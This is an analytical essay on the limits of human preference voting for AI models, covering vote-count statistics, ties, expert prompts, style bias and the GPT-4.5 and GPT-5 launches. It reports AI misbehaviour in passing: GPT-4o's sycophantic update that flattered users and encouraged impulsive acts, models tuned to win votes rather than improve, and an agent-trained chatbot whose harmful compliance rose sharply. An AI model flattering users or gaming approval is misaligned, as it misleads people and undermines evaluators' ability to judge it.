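People often judge work they do not understand by its results. Someone who cannot read code can see whether an app opens, and a spectator who cannot follow a chess grandmaster's plan can see who won. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents running the code as a way to get more reliable human preferences between programs. In the formula, a result is a second measurement of quality, often with a much smaller error than the first.

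The main objection to the third premise is that people can judge work by its results, and for many tasks this objection succeeds. But a result may arrive late or reveal only part of the work's quality. An app can open perfectly and still store passwords unsafely. A badly drafted contract may do no harm until there is a dispute. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers might have recovered anyway.

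Once models are good enough at a task, their results can also stop showing which model is better. A beginner at chess loses to both a strong club player and the world champion, and can tell which is stronger only by watching them play each other. Similarly, someone who asks two models for a simple website and gets a working one from each has reliable evidence that both are good enough for this job, but the job was too easy to show which is better.

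Mathematics offers the most reliable results. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of well-known open problems in a form that Lean, a program that checks each logical step, could verify. A person with no mathematical training can therefore know that such a proof is correct, if someone competent has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

But the check gives the same result for a textbook exercise as for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. To appreciate how hard a proof was, a person needs to know what others had tried and why it failed, or to trust someone who does. So people can accept that a model proved a famous theorem and still have no sense of how much better it is than last year's model, particularly if both give them the same answers to everyday requests, such as for recipes.

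Experts can sometimes tell judges in advance what to look for. Zouhar and colleagues gave their annotators notes of this kind, which let a person who could not have translated the sentence about the nurses check whether the Czech word is feminine. A hospital could do the same with a checklist for AI-written discharge letters. This makes judging easier, but an expert has to write each note, and a note written for an older model's mistakes may not cover a newer model's.

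### Which tasks the premise fits

The premise that improvements can exceed the judge's expertise fits best where quality lies in details that take training to see and where no clear result follows soon. Examples include translation into a language the user cannot read, legal drafting, much medical advice and research plans. The premise fits poorly for games, working software and calculations that a user can check, and for gross errors in any field, because a person without training can notice that an app's name changes three times in six sentences.

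In many jobs, users can judge some parts of the work but not others. A small business owner who asks for an online shop can judge the layout and test the checkout, but probably can't tell whether the shop is secure or applies tax rules correctly. If a new model improves only the security, the owner will see no progress, though the improvement may be worth more than a better layout.

Hard requests often come from people who can judge the answers, which weakens the premise somewhat. Programmers ask for most of the difficult code, lawyers presumably ask for most of the difficult contracts, and both can often tell whether the work is good. The judge's limited expertise should matter most when people ask for expert help outside their own field. A patient who asks about two medicines is least able to compare two models' answers and may have the most to gain from the better one.

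## How small differences disappear in preference votes

When judges' errors are random, enough votes will show which of two models is better. But the number needed rises steeply as the difference in quality shrinks, and for nearly equal models it can be more than anyone collects.

### The preference margin and the votes it requires

Suppose people compare answers from models A and B, and each person prefers A with probability p. The preference margin d is the distance between p and one half:

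d = |p − 1/2|

A margin of 0.10 means that one model wins 60% of the votes. If n people vote and the models are close, chance makes the share of votes for A vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% significance level, we conclude that the models differ only if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from one half. To have a 90% chance of reaching that cutoff (90% power), the true share must lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond it. So we need

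d = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.63/d²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of votes needed.

When two Arena scores differ by up to about 100 points, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a margin of roughly the difference divided by 695. The number of votes needed is therefore about 1.27 million divided by the square of the difference.

| Gap in Arena score | Expected share for the leader | Margin | Votes needed |
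|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 0.0014 | 1,270,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 0.0072 | 51,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 0.029 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.071 | 515 |
| 105 | 64.7% | 0.147 | 120 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.260 | 39 |

Someone who compared ten pairs of answers a day would need 12 days to detect a gap of 105 points and about 14 years to detect a gap of five.

The best models are often this close. At one point in 2026, Arena rated Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 at 1506 and 1505, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500. Arena had collected about five million votes on all its models by February 2026, and detecting a one-point gap by comparing two models directly would take about a quarter of that number. Arena can also compare two models through opponents they share, but that takes more votes in total. Since November 2025, Arena has published the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow beside each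 model's rank. It treats models as tied if these ranges overlap.

### How often votes are too few

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) used this formula to check whether existing comparisons had enough votes. Of 34 pairs of models on Arena with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, six (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect.

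Most of the pairs were easy to tell apart. The median margin across all 34 was 0.32, which 26 votes are enough to detect. That margin corresponds to a gap of about 265 Arena points, far wider than the gaps at the top of the leaderboard in 2026, so near-ties should be much more common among today's best models than in this sample.

Lee found that 41% of code pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. The votes came from BigCodeArena, where people can run the programs before choosing, so Lee concludes that code remains hard to judge even when voters can see it work. However, the figure covers 66 pairs, some with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, a model that truly wins 70% of the time would get four, five or six votes about a third of the time, making the pair look nearly tied. The 41% may therefore partly reflect small samples, and we can't fairly compare it with the 17.6%.

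Lee's main conclusion doesn't depend on those percentages. When a vote produces no clear winner, often too few people voted to reveal a real difference between the models. For example, if people prefer a new model 55% of the time, a test with 200 votes will show a statistically significant difference only about 29% of the time.

Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes first and using the result to work out how many more are needed. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that about 730 are needed. But 50 votes give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for that model's true share runs from about 42% to 70%, so 70 votes might be enough, or the other model might be better.

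### How easy requests dilute a difference

A margin also depends on what people ask. Suppose one request in ten is hard, and a new model wins 65% of the votes on those requests. On the rest, voters see no difference and choose at random. The model's overall share is then 51.5%. Detecting that lead takes about 11,700 votes, compared with 117 if every request were hard. In general, if a fraction f of votes reflects a real difference and the rest are guesses, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1/f².

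The main reason to choose prompts (Arena's term for users' requests) instead of accepting whatever people type is that it takes fewer votes. Someone who writes 117 hard prompts needs only 117 votes. Someone who picks the hard prompts out of ordinary traffic has to collect about 1,170 votes to find them, still a tenth of what the unsorted vote requires. A fixed set also ensures that no model gets easier prompts than its rivals. The drawback is that the result applies to the chosen prompts and may be a poor guide to what most users would notice.

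The evidence that curated prompts help is mixed. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions, and found that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena. Lee argues that MT-Bench therefore produces larger margins, but its median margin was slightly smaller than Arena's (0.285 against 0.321), and near-ties were about as common (three of 15 pairs). Lee also reports that differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench with equal numbers of votes, which is hard to reconcile with those margins. A fixed set probably helps only if voters can see differences between the models' answers to its prompts.

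### Votes that name no winner

Voters who see no difference obscure the other voters' preference less if they declare a tie than if they guess. If 35% of voters see no difference and declare a tie, detecting the preference among the others takes about 1.5 times as many total votes as it would if everyone had seen a difference. If that 35% guess instead, it takes about 2.4 times as many.

Ties shrink the gap between two models' scores because each tie counts as half a win for each model. If model A gets 65% of the votes that name a winner, those votes alone would put it about 108 points ahead. If 35% of all votes are ties, counting them cuts its lead to about 69 points. Even a tie on an easy question, such as the capital of Peru, counts as evidence that the two models are equally good in general.

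Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether draws should affect models' ratings. They used about 160,000 Arena votes on text, search and image requests, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Removing the same number of votes at random brought no improvement. The small gain from ignoring draws suggests that a draw contains little information about which model is better. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* instead builds ties into the statistical model and reports a significantly better fit to Arena's votes.

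To find out what produces draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests, those rated 0, as on the others. If 35% of the others ended in a draw, about 48% of the easiest would. Draws were also 1.35 times as likely on the most objective requests, where two good models should give the same answer.

So very easy requests do end in draws more often, as we would expect if answers had reached a task ceiling. But draw rates did not clearly differ among requests rated 1 to 5 for difficulty, and an AI model assigned the ratings. Some draws are probably also votes for "both are bad", which made up about a fifth of votes in the data Chen and colleagues analysed. Counting these failures together with ties between two good answers could hide part of the effect of easy requests.

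Even on the easiest requests, about half the votes named a winner. Some of those voters may have noticed a real difference in tone or detail, while others may have guessed. When neither answer could be more correct, voters may still not call a tie, because they can find another reason to choose.

It is less clear whether similar models tie more often. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between two models' ratings hardly affected how often they tied, though ties were slightly rarer in the tenth of contests with the widest gaps. Lee found a median tie rate of 21.1% for pairs with margins of 0.10 or less, compared with 11.4% for all 34 pairs. The findings may differ because Lee measured how people voted on each pair, while Tang and colleagues compared the models' overall ratings. Two models with quite different ratings can give equally good answers to many everyday requests.

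### Arena's expert prompts

In November 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, began ranking models separately on prompts that seem to come from experts. It already had a category for hard prompts, announced in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024). A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy, and about a third of prompts do. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, only 5.5% count as expert. For example, a request to explain how Kakutani's fixed-point theorem proves that Nash equilibria exist counts as expert, while a question about removing algae from an aquarium counts only as hard.

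Models' scores are further apart on expert prompts than on prompts overall. LMArena drew random samples with equal numbers of votes, so that extra noise in a small category could not explain the wider spread. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. Distinguishing the top model from the thirtieth would take about 410 votes on all prompts and about 190 on expert prompts.

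The next month, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' scores on general and expert prompts, with style control applied. Reasoning models typically did better on expert prompts than on general ones, with a median difference of +15 points, while the median for other models was −9. GPT-4.5, for example, lost 17 points. The clearest contrast was between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1:

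| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Leader's expected share | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | Grok, 50.7% | about 51,000 |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | Opus, 64.7% | about 120 |

A user would have had almost no chance of telling which model people preferred on general prompts, but the preference was clear enough on expert prompts that a class of students could have detected it in an afternoon.

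Some of the 105-point gap is probably luck, because Opus 4.5 had been out for only about a week and had the largest expert advantage of all 139 models. In November the margins of error on the top 30 expert scores ranged from 12 to 36 points. But even if both models' scores had a margin of 36 points, the margin on the gap would be only about 51, and Opus would still be clearly ahead.

### Harder prompts or better judges

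The expert ranking changes both the prompts and the voters, because people on Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, and those who write expert prompts probably know more than the average visitor. In the earlier formula for an imperfect judge, a larger difference in quality and a smaller judging error have the same effect. So a task ceiling, the judge's limit, or both could have hidden Opus's lead on general prompts.

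We also don't know how expert the voters are. LMArena had an AI model infer expertise from the wording of each prompt and did not check who wrote it. A student who pastes in an exam question about Kakutani's theorem would count as an expert but might not know which answer is right.

Arena does not seem to have separated the two explanations since then, and no title in its list of research posts up to November 2026 suggests such a study. The closest is a July 2026 analysis in which Arena used AI agents to check more than 1.3 million factual claims in answers that people had voted on. About 13% of the claims were false, so there was room for improvement, but models' accuracy was only weakly correlated with how much people preferred them. Because both measures covered the same answers, this suggests that voters have trouble judging accuracy, and Arena says that people find it hard to evaluate.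 But the correlation could also be weak because a model can avoid errors by saying very little, and a voter may reasonably prefer a helpful answer with one small mistake.

A cleaner test is to give different judges the same answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts each compared the same pairs of answers. In 2,885 cases, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases. Most of the disagreements cancelled out, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

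Jha warns that this stability would not hold for a long leaderboard. Replacing the crowd with experts typically changed the difference between two models' win rates by about 2.6 percentage points, which is enough to reorder models with similar win rates. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one model would change places on a leaderboard of six models, and an 86% chance on a leaderboard of ten.

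In the Arena result, Opus's expected share against Grok rose by about 15 percentage points between general and expert prompts, roughly six times the typical change Jha found from replacing the judges alone. This suggests the harder prompts caused much of the rise. The evidence is weak, though, because the experts in Jha's data disagreed with each other on half the comparisons and were not judging answers to their own questions. Opus and Grok were also an extreme pair, so we should expect an unusually large change.

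Votes also appear to depend on who casts them. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, studied about 108,000 comparisons on a platform run by the data company Scale, which knew its users' professions from their CVs. They tested whether profession helped to predict which model a person would choose. If profession had no effect, their test statistic would average 209, but it was 393, and still 305 after they accounted for the topic of the request. Topic therefore explains about half of the excess, and profession still matters among people asking about the same subject. On coding requests, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other people did.

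However, Gu and colleagues also found that professionals ask harder questions in their own fields. Doctors and software engineers may prefer different models partly because they give the models different tasks, even within one topic. To separate the effects of expertise and prompt difficulty properly, Arena would have to show experts and ordinary visitors the same answers to both easy and hard prompts, and see whether expertise or harder prompts widened the gap.

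Random errors and easy requests cannot reverse a lead, so they don't explain why Grok was slightly ahead on general prompts. The five-point gap may be noise. If it is real, general voters must have liked something about Grok's answers that expert voters cared about less.

### What an average over all prompts hides

Expert prompts are only 5.5% of the total, so a 105-point lead on them adds about six points to a model's overall lead. A company could make its model much better for experts and still raise its overall score so little that detecting the change would take tens of thousands of votes.

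An average can also hide strengths that cancel out. If one model wins 65% of votes on programming, the other wins 65% on writing, and the two kinds of request are equally common, the models will tie overall. They would also tie if they gave identical answers to everything, so the overall result doesn't show that programmers tend to prefer one model and writers the other.

Which model ranks first can therefore depend on how much weight each kind of prompt gets. When LMArena gave equal weight to the eight largest occupational fields, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. On expert prompts it came fourth, behind three Claude models, although the margins of error overlapped. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that leaderboard designers set these priorities even though users and organisations have different goals. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* trains a language model to predict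 a ranking for each prompt, rather than one for each category.

Splitting the votes leaves fewer in each category, which makes small differences harder to detect. Detecting a 20-point gap on expert prompts takes about 3,200 expert votes, and two models would need about 58,000 ordinary contests against each other to produce that many. A modest improvement for experts can therefore go undetected in the overall score, because the other votes dilute it, and in the expert score, because there are too few votes.

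## When raters respond to style instead of substance

If raters can't see a new model's improvement, the model should get about half the votes. If it keeps losing, either its answers are worse for the requests people made, or raters share a preference for something the other model's answers have more of.

### GPT-5 on SEAL Showdown

One example of a steady loss comes from *SEAL Showdown*, a ranking based on blind comparisons. It is run by Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. The voters are unpaid volunteers who get free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale's chat application occasionally shows them two answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from a rival. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes most requests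 as answerable with a high-school or undergraduate education.

In November 2025 Scale added the reasoning version of GPT-5, which can put low, medium or high effort into its intermediate steps. The ranking already included GPT-5 Chat, which skips those steps. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly outscore it, so models can tie. These were the ranks among 22 models:

| Version | With style control | Without style control |
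|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 |

More effort generally improved test results. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* reports that the three effort levels took the top three places on LiveBench, a set of tasks with checkable answers, and that high effort scored best on reasoning and coding. But Showdown's users ranked low effort above medium and medium above high. Scale says this order holds with and without style control, except that low and medium effort tie without it.

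Scale checked whether GPT-5 did better on programming. On coding requests alone, low effort came 8th of 18 models, medium 16th and high last. Scale also wondered whether people in the middle of a conversation were judging differently from people who had set out to test a model. It therefore asked annotators to write prompts that would expose differences between GPT-5 and 12 other models. Leaving out ties, GPT-5 won only 25% to 35% of comparisons against nine of them. It won 45% against o3, 46% against Llama 4 Maverick and 53% against o4-mini. (Scale puts the total at 846 comparisons, but the numbers it lists for each opponent add up to 918.)

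These losses are too large to be chance. With about 80 comparisons, a model that truly wins half the time would win 35% or fewer only about once in 200 tries. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model and one of the nine opponents, won 69% of the time.

Scale's earlier comparison of Anthropic's Claude models with and without extended thinking looks much more like an example of an unseen gain. Thinking made little difference on easy requests, but on hard ones raters preferred the thinking versions. Hard requests were too rare for that preference to affect the ranking much.

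The GPT-5 study doesn't establish why people disliked the answers, and Scale did not report whether they were less accurate than rivals' answers. Scale cautions that OpenAI tuned this version for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and that coding questions in a chat may not represent that work. GPT-5 also came first in Arena's text ranking at launch, according to Tom's Guide, so raters elsewhere did not share the dislike. Scale also has a commercial interest in concluding that capability tests don't measure what people prefer. Still, GPT-5 Chat ranked near the top, which suggests the problem was how OpenAI tuned the reasoning version for conversation, or how that version presented its answers, more than a general lack of ability.

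### GPT-4o against GPT-5

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, some users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies, tested the complaint with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Neither model tested was a reasoning model. The evaluators wrote prompts on subjects where personality matters, such as venting or sensitive life advice, and chose between the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with 9% ties.

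This result is too weak to support Surge's conclusion that there was "a clear preference for GPT-4o". Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of roughly 774 votes, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. It would take around 3,500 votes to reliably detect a margin that small. The prompts also left out science and advanced reasoning, where GPT-5 had the most to offer.

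These evaluators saw differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5, even though their votes split almost evenly. Few called a tie, and they wrote detailed reasons for their choices. They flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. One evaluator disliked GPT-4o's reassurance because it came with no constructive advice. Another felt that GPT-4o had understood a vulnerability that GPT-5 missed. The vote was close at least partly because these opposing preferences cancelled out.

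An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could compare the two models blind. VentureBeat reported that, among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. The developer used GPT-5 without reasoning and told both models to write short, unformatted answers, because otherwise people could easily recognise them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes much of what people were arguing about and doesn't test how well GPT-5 answers when it has more time to reason.

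People chose whether to post their results, so the slight majority may not represent everyone who voted. Individual results were also noisy, since someone who guessed in all 20 rounds would have about an even chance of choosing one model or the other at least 12 times. The site was a good way for users to find out that their preference was weaker than they thought, but we can't use it to determine which model most people preferred.

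### Why confident answers get the benefit of the doubt

Raters can see that an answer is long, neat and confident in tone more easily than they can check its facts. These features are often reasonable clues to quality, because a writer who knows a subject usually has more to say about it and hedges less. But a language model can write this way even when its facts are wrong, and raters who rely on these features will then all overrate its answers.

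Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found early evidence that raters respond to style instead of substance. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in models' answers, and another group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request lowered them much less.

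Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to sound either authoritative or uncertain. They checked 300 answers for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive answers. When models sounded uncertain, the crowd reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because good answers may sound more assertive. The missed errors are better evidence, though they rely on the researchers' own judgment and the models are now very old.

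*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a newer study, supports the finding about missed errors. When people looked for flaws in a model's reasoning, a confident tone cut their odds of noticing one by about 39%, but it did not make them report more trust or agreement. The tone seems to have made errors harder to notice, and people who missed an error relied on the answer as if it were sound.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways of presenting information to people who were judging whether claims were true. The presentation that improved their accuracy most was only moderately popular, and the most popular one did not reliably improve it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 real conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and two users had picked the option with the most errors. These are too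 few cases to estimate a rate, and most of the conversations were not about facts.

People also like answers that agree with them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

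Too much flattery can lower approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings of trust and competence rose as answers went from critical to moderately supportive, then fell when the answers became openly sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise found that average satisfaction was highest with an ordinary chatbot, at 4.41, and lowest with one designed to be objective, at 3.76. A company that wants votes would therefore benefit from making its model pleasant but not obviously flattering.

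### How style control works

To build style control into Arena's scores, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The equation becomes

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' ratings, each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The method estimates the ratings and the weights together from all the votes.

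For length, the method first calculates the difference as (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), where L is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The method then divides the result by the standard deviation so that the weights are comparable across features.

In 2024, Arena's weight for answer length was 0.249, about eight times the next largest style weight. If two models have equal ratings after Arena corrects for style, and one writes an answer that is longer by one standard deviation but formatted the same way, that answer should win about 56% of the votes. Without the correction, a model whose answers were always that much longer would be rated about 43 points above the other.

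The correction covers only features that researchers have thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to emoji and emotional tone. On Arena, very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Adding these controls lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7's. The extended correction still did not account for confident wording or for whether an answer agreed with the user.

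Style control can also remove real quality. An answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other one left out, and good headings can make instructions easier to follow. Researchers cannot tell from the votes alone how much of the preference for length reflects real quality. To find out, they would have to vary the presentation while keeping the content the same.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether the correction brings rankings closer to measured capability. They used about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. For 38 models, they compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting. The adjusted ranking also did slightly worse on six other tests, but all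 the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Yet the correction can greatly change an individual model's rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to 1st when a visitor switched style control on. GPT-5.3 was not among the models that Zilinskas and colleagues could match to the index, so the many people who would find 1st more believable would be relying on what they already think of the model.

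Showdown's style control adjusts rankings for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. The adjustment moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 12th and GPT-5 at low effort from 18th to 14th, so presentation clearly mattered. But GPT-5's reasoning versions still ranked low. Their tone may have put people off, or their answers may have been less useful, and we can't tell which from the adjusted rankings.

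### When winning votes is mistaken for progress

If raters reward style, a model can also seem to improve without becoming more capable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's own tests generally looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, but began withdrawing it three days later because it was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

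Developers can also train for a leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. On difficult Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Anyone who saw only these win rates would have thought the second version much more capable, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. An AI judged the comparisons in place of human voters, and the extra training may have taught the model something useful about answering such prompts.

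Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. If their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but this calculation doesn't depend on their motives.

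*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that shows more directly what happens when developers train on votes. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. People then compared the chatbots blind, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. Each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it.

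Even after style control, eight of the ten chatbots gained ground on an unchanged reference model, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. On 12 capability tests, the median chatbot closed only another 2% of the gap between the base model and the reference. The correlation between changes in votes and changes in test results was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models.

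Some of the gains were probably real improvements for users. The chatbot that gained most raised its median answer length from 61 tokens, a few sentences at most, to 508, and people may well have needed the extra detail. Another gained 98 points without writing longer answers. But the chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters while its scores on the capability tests fell, mostly because it stopped putting its answers in the format the tests required. Its score on a test of harmful compliance, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

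## Two releases that disappointed: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which did far better than GPT-4o on tests but still disappointed many of the people who tried them. If people miss gains because most requests are easy and most judges are not experts, they should have noticed these gains more on hard requests, and skilled judges should have noticed them most. Evidence from the two launches only partly supports this prediction, and some of the disappointment had other causes.

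### GPT-4.5's gains on tests

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it its largest and best model for chat. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy as saying that the model's pretraining used ten times as much computing as GPT-4's. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and the table, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), also shows o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier.

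| Test | Content | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | PhD-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SimpleQA | short questions about hard-to-know facts | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | real problems in open-source software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o were large, but anyone with a hard problem in mathematics or programming already had a better model. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and 15 times as much for output text. Fortune (2025) took the launch as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead.

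GPT-4.5 did beat all of OpenAI's other models on factual knowledge. It answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 got 37.1% wrong and GPT-4o got 61.8% wrong, so both models answered nearly every question. Users could easily miss the improvement, because someone who doesn't already know the answers would have to look up each one to notice that more of them were right.

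### What OpenAI's testers preferred

OpenAI also had people compare GPT-4.5's answers with GPT-4o's. The raters preferred GPT-4.5 on 63.2% of professional queries, 57.0% of everyday ones and 56.8% of creative ones, according to DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*. The AI commentator Nathan Labenz also gave the 63% figure for professional queries. On Arena's scale, these win rates correspond to leads of about 94, 49 and 48 points. It would take about 150 votes to detect the preference on professional queries and about 540 to detect the one on everyday queries.

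The gap between professional and everyday queries would make sense if everyday answers had less room to improve. The figure for creative queries is harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious limit to how good a story can be, and OpenAI had advertised the model's creativity. Either GPT-4.5 was not a much better writer than GPT-4o, or the testers often couldn't tell that it was.

A 57% win rate could mean that testers found GPT-4.5 clearly better on 14% of everyday queries and guessed on the rest, or that they saw a difference every time but disagreed about which answer was better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the comparison repeated with an "about the same" button, which would help separate these possibilities. In *On GPT-4.5*, he also quotes Labenz's reminder that GPT-4, widely remembered as a huge leap, beat GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30.

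GPT-4.5 also did well in blind voting on Arena. Soon after its release, it ranked first in many categories, including creative writing, coding and hard prompts, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. So a large group of voters could see the improvement, even though one person trying the model for an afternoon might not have.

### Karpathy's five prompts

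Karpathy, who had early access to GPT-4.5, wrote that "everything is a little bit better," but not in ways that were easy to point to. Karpathy asked followers to vote between two unlabelled answers to each of five humorous prompts, one by GPT-4.5 and one by an older model. Willison identifies the older model as GPT-4o, while most other accounts call it GPT-4.

Voters preferred the older model, GPT-4, on four of the five prompts. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-4.5 received 56% of the vote on the first prompt, 43% on the second and 35% on the third. Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time and suggested that the testers had "high taste", according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025).

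The poll is weak evidence about the models in general, however many people voted, because it covered only five prompts, with one answer per model for each. If most people would prefer GPT-4.5's answer on 57% of all prompts, it would still win at most one of five randomly chosen prompts about 11% of the time.

But on the third prompt, voters preferred the older model's answer by nearly two to one. People who couldn't see a difference would have split more evenly, so the voters must have shared a preference for something in that answer. The argument about taste was over whether that preference was a mistake.

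### The dispute over taste

Several admirers of GPT-4.5 blamed the voters. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI, said that ranking models by their writing requires people to recognise good writing, and that many can't. The writer Nabeel Qureshi was shocked by the vote on the poem because the difference seemed obvious to him.

This hypothesis is reasonable, given how differently general readers and trained writers judged AI prose in the experiments on literary writing. But no one gave Karpathy's five pairs to trained writers. Karpathy also knew which model had written each answer, and he warned that same week that such informal tests are too open to confirmation bias and use samples that are too small.

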